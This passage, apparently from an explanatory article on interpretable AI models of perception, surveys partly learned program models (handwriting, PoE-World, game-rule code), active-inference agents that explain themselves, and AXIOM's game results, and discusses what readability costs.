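Recordings of x alone determine only the sum of the two variances. If the sum is 10, one model could set var(n) to 9 and var(u) to 1, and a second could do the reverse. Both would give every recording the same probability. But when the level is 10 decibels above average, the first model attributes 9 decibels to the whistle and the second attributes 1. Both models use the label "whistle", and their fit to the data doesn't show which attribution is right.

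Training can make a partly written, partly learned model harder to read. Cusimano and colleagues learned which kind of source their auditory scene model was missing from its mistake with the sound of chalk. If the model had included a learned remainder, the remainder could have absorbed the scraping. The model would have fitted the recording better, but the researchers would have lost the mistake that showed them what was missing. A larger remainder could also absorb sound that belongs to the named sources in other recordings.

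To keep the model readable, designers can keep the flexible part small, train it separately, or supply recordings of the whistle alone. They can also change n, render the result and check that only the whistle gets louder. Or they can put the learned part in the prior over the named variables, so that it affects the signal only through them.

Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake's 2020 model of handwritten characters is partly written and partly learned. A program they wrote draws one stroke at a time. Neural networks take the drawing so far as input and output probabilities for where the pen goes next, what path it takes and whether to stop. A renderer, also written by hand, then turns the strokes into ink. Because the networks can't produce pixels directly, every character the model draws or infers comes with a readable list of strokes. The list doesn't show why a particular third stroke is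 likely, because the networks compute that probability.

Cusimano and colleagues have proposed a similar approach for hearing, in which neural networks would supply richer priors within their hand-written model of sources and events. Their published model doesn't include this. Such priors would need care, because one flexible enough to let a single source make any sequence of sounds could attribute all the sounds of a street to one source. The model's "number of sources" variable would then no longer count what people hear as sources.

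### Learning the program itself

In these designs, a person writes the program and training fills in parts of it. A more ambitious approach is to write only a programming language and let the system learn the program. Bayesian Program Learning, the 2015 handwriting model from which Feinman and Lake's model grew, was an early success. Lake and colleagues specified that strokes consist of simpler movements and can start from or join one another. From a single image of an unfamiliar character, the system infers a program that could have drawn it. It can rerun the program with slight variations to write new examples.

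In one test, the system was given one example of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. Feinman and Lake's version, with neural networks in the prior, was wrong 5.7% of the time. Replacing the hand-designed probabilities with networks did not improve accuracy on this task, but it removed many assumptions about what typical strokes look like.

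The Apperception Engine of Evans and colleagues learns logical rules from sensor readings. For a sensor that switches on and off at every step, its theory has to include the starting state, the rules for switching, and the fact that nothing can be on and off at once. The objects, properties and rules of a theory must also form a connected whole, which rules out a bare list of readings. The engine searches through increasingly complex kinds of theory and prefers the shortest one that reproduces the readings. It predicted missing and future readings better than neural baselines in several small domains, including simple tunes, and reached human level on a test of completing sequences. But the computation needed for the search grows quickly, so the examples were tiny by the standards of vision or hearing.

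Games allow a test at a larger scale. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which an agent held beliefs about which program was running a game, and chose actions partly to find out. It learned simplified Atari games about as quickly as people did, and its progress over time looked fairly similar to theirs. However, the agent searched among programs in the language the games were written in. Da Costa and colleagues point out that its hypotheses were therefore certain to include the correct one, which nobody can guarantee for the real world, and that more complex games would involve too many possible programs to search.

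Language models have made the search easier because they can propose plausible code directly. PoE-World, a 2025 system by Wasu Piriyakulkij, Kevin Ellis and colleagues, has a language model write many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of a game. It combines them by multiplying their predictions:

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^w₁ × p₂(next state)^w₂ × …

The weights w are fitted to observations. For example, one program might give a ball an 80% chance of continuing straight and a 20% chance of bouncing, while a second program, which checks for walls, gives 10% and 90%. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for continuing and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for bouncing, so the combined model gives a bounce about a 95% chance. The system learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and an agent that planned with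 them could also handle new levels.

Also in 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to turn a game's rules and some records of play into Python code. A conventional search algorithm then used the code to plan moves. They tested this method on ten board and card games, four of them invented for the study. In nine of the ten, it played at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did when asked for each move directly.

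People can read much of a learned program like these. They can set the ball's position to any value, run one step and see the result, which was very hard to do with Rayworld. Names are still a weak point. When a language model calls a function "gravity", the name is one of McDermott's wishful mnemonics, and someone still has to check what the function does. Reading each small program in PoE-World may also not be enough to understand a prediction, because the prediction depends on the weights and on all the other programs.

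These programs are incomplete models of perception. PoE-World receives a list of objects and their positions, and Lehrach and colleagues' programs receive game states and moves. Getting from pixels to such a list is a large part of what vision does. If a system uses a neural network for that step, its rules are still readable, but the state they operate on may be wrong.

### Agents that explain themselves

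Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent is built around a generative model. The agent perceives by inferring what caused its observations. It acts to bring about observations that are probable under the model, so the designer specifies the agent's goals by making desirable outcomes probable. The agent also favours actions that will reduce its uncertainty.

Because the model is explicit, some researchers expect such agents to be able to explain themselves. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin and colleagues, 2023) proposes an architecture that would track the factors behind its own decisions in a form people could audit. The proposal is only a design, so it isn't evidence that the explanations would be right.

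Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, simulated a small agent of this kind. It starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward, the opposite arm contains something unpleasant, and a third location has a cue that shows which arm has the reward. The agent visits the cue and then the reward. When asked to explain each move, it replies that it first explored the cue location because it did not know where the reward was, and that it then knew where the reward was and went to get it.

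These answers are correct, but the agent infers them afterwards by selecting which of several reasons best accounts for what it did. It doesn't look up the calculation that chose its moves. Parr and Pezzulo wrote the possible reasons and the sentence patterns by hand, so the agent could not have given any other reason.

Parr and Pezzulo then asked the agent for an explanation when it hadn't moved, and it described a move anyway. Its first account was incoherent, since it said it hadn't known where the reward was but had gone straight to it. Asked again, it treated its first answer as evidence and produced a consistent story, in which it had guessed wrong. They see explanation in general as confabulation that evidence constrains to varying degrees.

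The simulation is a good argument for reading an agent's variables instead of its explanations. When the agent was asked about a move it never made, its model assigned no sequence of moves a high probability. The agent's explanation alone gave no reason to doubt it, but anyone who looked at those probabilities would have known not to trust it.

### An object model that grows during play

Parr and Pezzulo's maze had a handful of states, all written in advance. Da Costa and colleagues ask what it would take for an agent to learn an interpretable model of a much larger world. They want a family of models that can express almost any natural environment but is still small enough to search, and in which every model is interpretable and fast to use. They acknowledge that the first two requirements are in tension. They suggest, among other things, describing complicated motion as a series of simple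 pieces. A ball on a pool table, for instance, follows one linear rule in the open and others near each cushion. With enough pieces, such a model can approximate almost any motion, though it may then be too large to read.

Their paper is a roadmap, and its section on AI safety offers only a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. As evidence that parts of the plan work, they cite AXIOM, a system that Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) built to learn simple video games from pixels.

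AXIOM's designers wrote down that the screen contains objects, that each object has a position, colour and size, that objects move in linear pieces, and that an object's behaviour can depend on whatever is nearest to it. AXIOM learns how many objects there are, what types they come in, which motions occur, and when each motion starts. It uses no neural networks. For each new observation y, it compares the best score among its existing categories with a threshold:

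threshold = log p₀(y) + log α

Here p₀(y) is the probability density of y under a new, empty category, and α sets how readily the model adds categories. If p₀(y) is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the threshold corresponds to a density of 0.001. If the best existing category gives y a density of 0.005, AXIOM assigns y to it, but if that density is only 0.0002, AXIOM creates a new category. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge categories. For example, after several separate losses at the bottom of the screen, a merged category can predict a lost point wherever the ball is missed along that edge.

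Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they designed for the comparison. The table shows the average total score after 10,000 steps. In the version with a fixed distance, a person set how close two objects must be to affect each other, so AXIOM did not have to learn this distance.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM, fixed distance | BBF | DreamerV3 |
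|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −76 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 34 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −18 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −22 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 234 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 209 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 189 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 231 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 192 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −38 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the best average score in six of the ten games and tied for the best in two. It scored below both BBF and DreamerV3 in the other two, Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe it as equal or better in every game. With the fixed distance, it outscored both in all ten, but that distance has to be tuned for each game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

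The games suit AXIOM's assumptions. Every object is a sprite in a single colour, so a model that detects patches of uniform colour can find them easily. The comparison also covers only early learning. In games where the deep-learning agents seemed to play no better than at random, they improved with more training.

One experiment shows a practical benefit of a readable model. Halfway through a game, the researchers changed the colours of the objects. AXIOM classified them as new object types and had to relearn their behaviour. Because the researchers could see that it identified types by colour and shape, they were able to make it use shape alone after the change and then reconnect the recoloured objects to their old types, which restored its performance. With DreamerV3, they would first have had to find out where and how the network represents colour.

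### What readability costs

The results here don't show that readable models are generally less accurate. 3DP3 was usually more accurate than the network that supplied its initial estimate, and AXIOM learned most of its games faster than the models it was compared with. A written assumption helps when it is true but can reduce performance when it is false. In 3DP3, allowing for contact between objects helped with the bowl but not with the coffee can. Merging categories raised AXIOM's score in Gold from 45 to 190, but lowered it in Cross from −34 to −68 because merging too early discouraged exploration.

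Extra computing time is a more consistent drawback, at least for models that search. Yildirim and colleagues avoided it by training a network to do the inference, which made the inference less readable. Kiruga and colleagues keep the search but try to use it only when necessary. Their system can first make a quick guess and render it. If the result looks like the photograph, the system accepts the guess. If the error is large, as it tends to be for strange viewpoints, the system runs the full search. In their tests, this reconstructed unusual views more accurately than fast networks trained on at least as much data. People may save effort in a similar way. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) argues that vision often doesn't need to recover the whole scene behind an image, and that people do so approximately and "as-needed".

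The main drawback is probably the human effort required. People had to write the face program, the rules of contact and AXIOM's definition of an object, and each works only in the domain it was written for. Heins and colleagues name this as their main limitation and hope that future systems will discover such assumptions, though the discovered assumptions would again be unlabelled.

It is hard to measure how much readability itself reduces performance, because the systems in these comparisons differ in much more than whether their variables have names. 3DP3 and DenseFusion also differ in computing time, and AXIOM and DreamerV3 differ in almost everything. The autoencoders that Yildirim and colleagues trained come closest to a fair comparison, since they shared the face model's inference architecture and replaced its written renderer with a learned one. But that test measured how well each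 model matched a monkey's brain, not how accurate its perception was.
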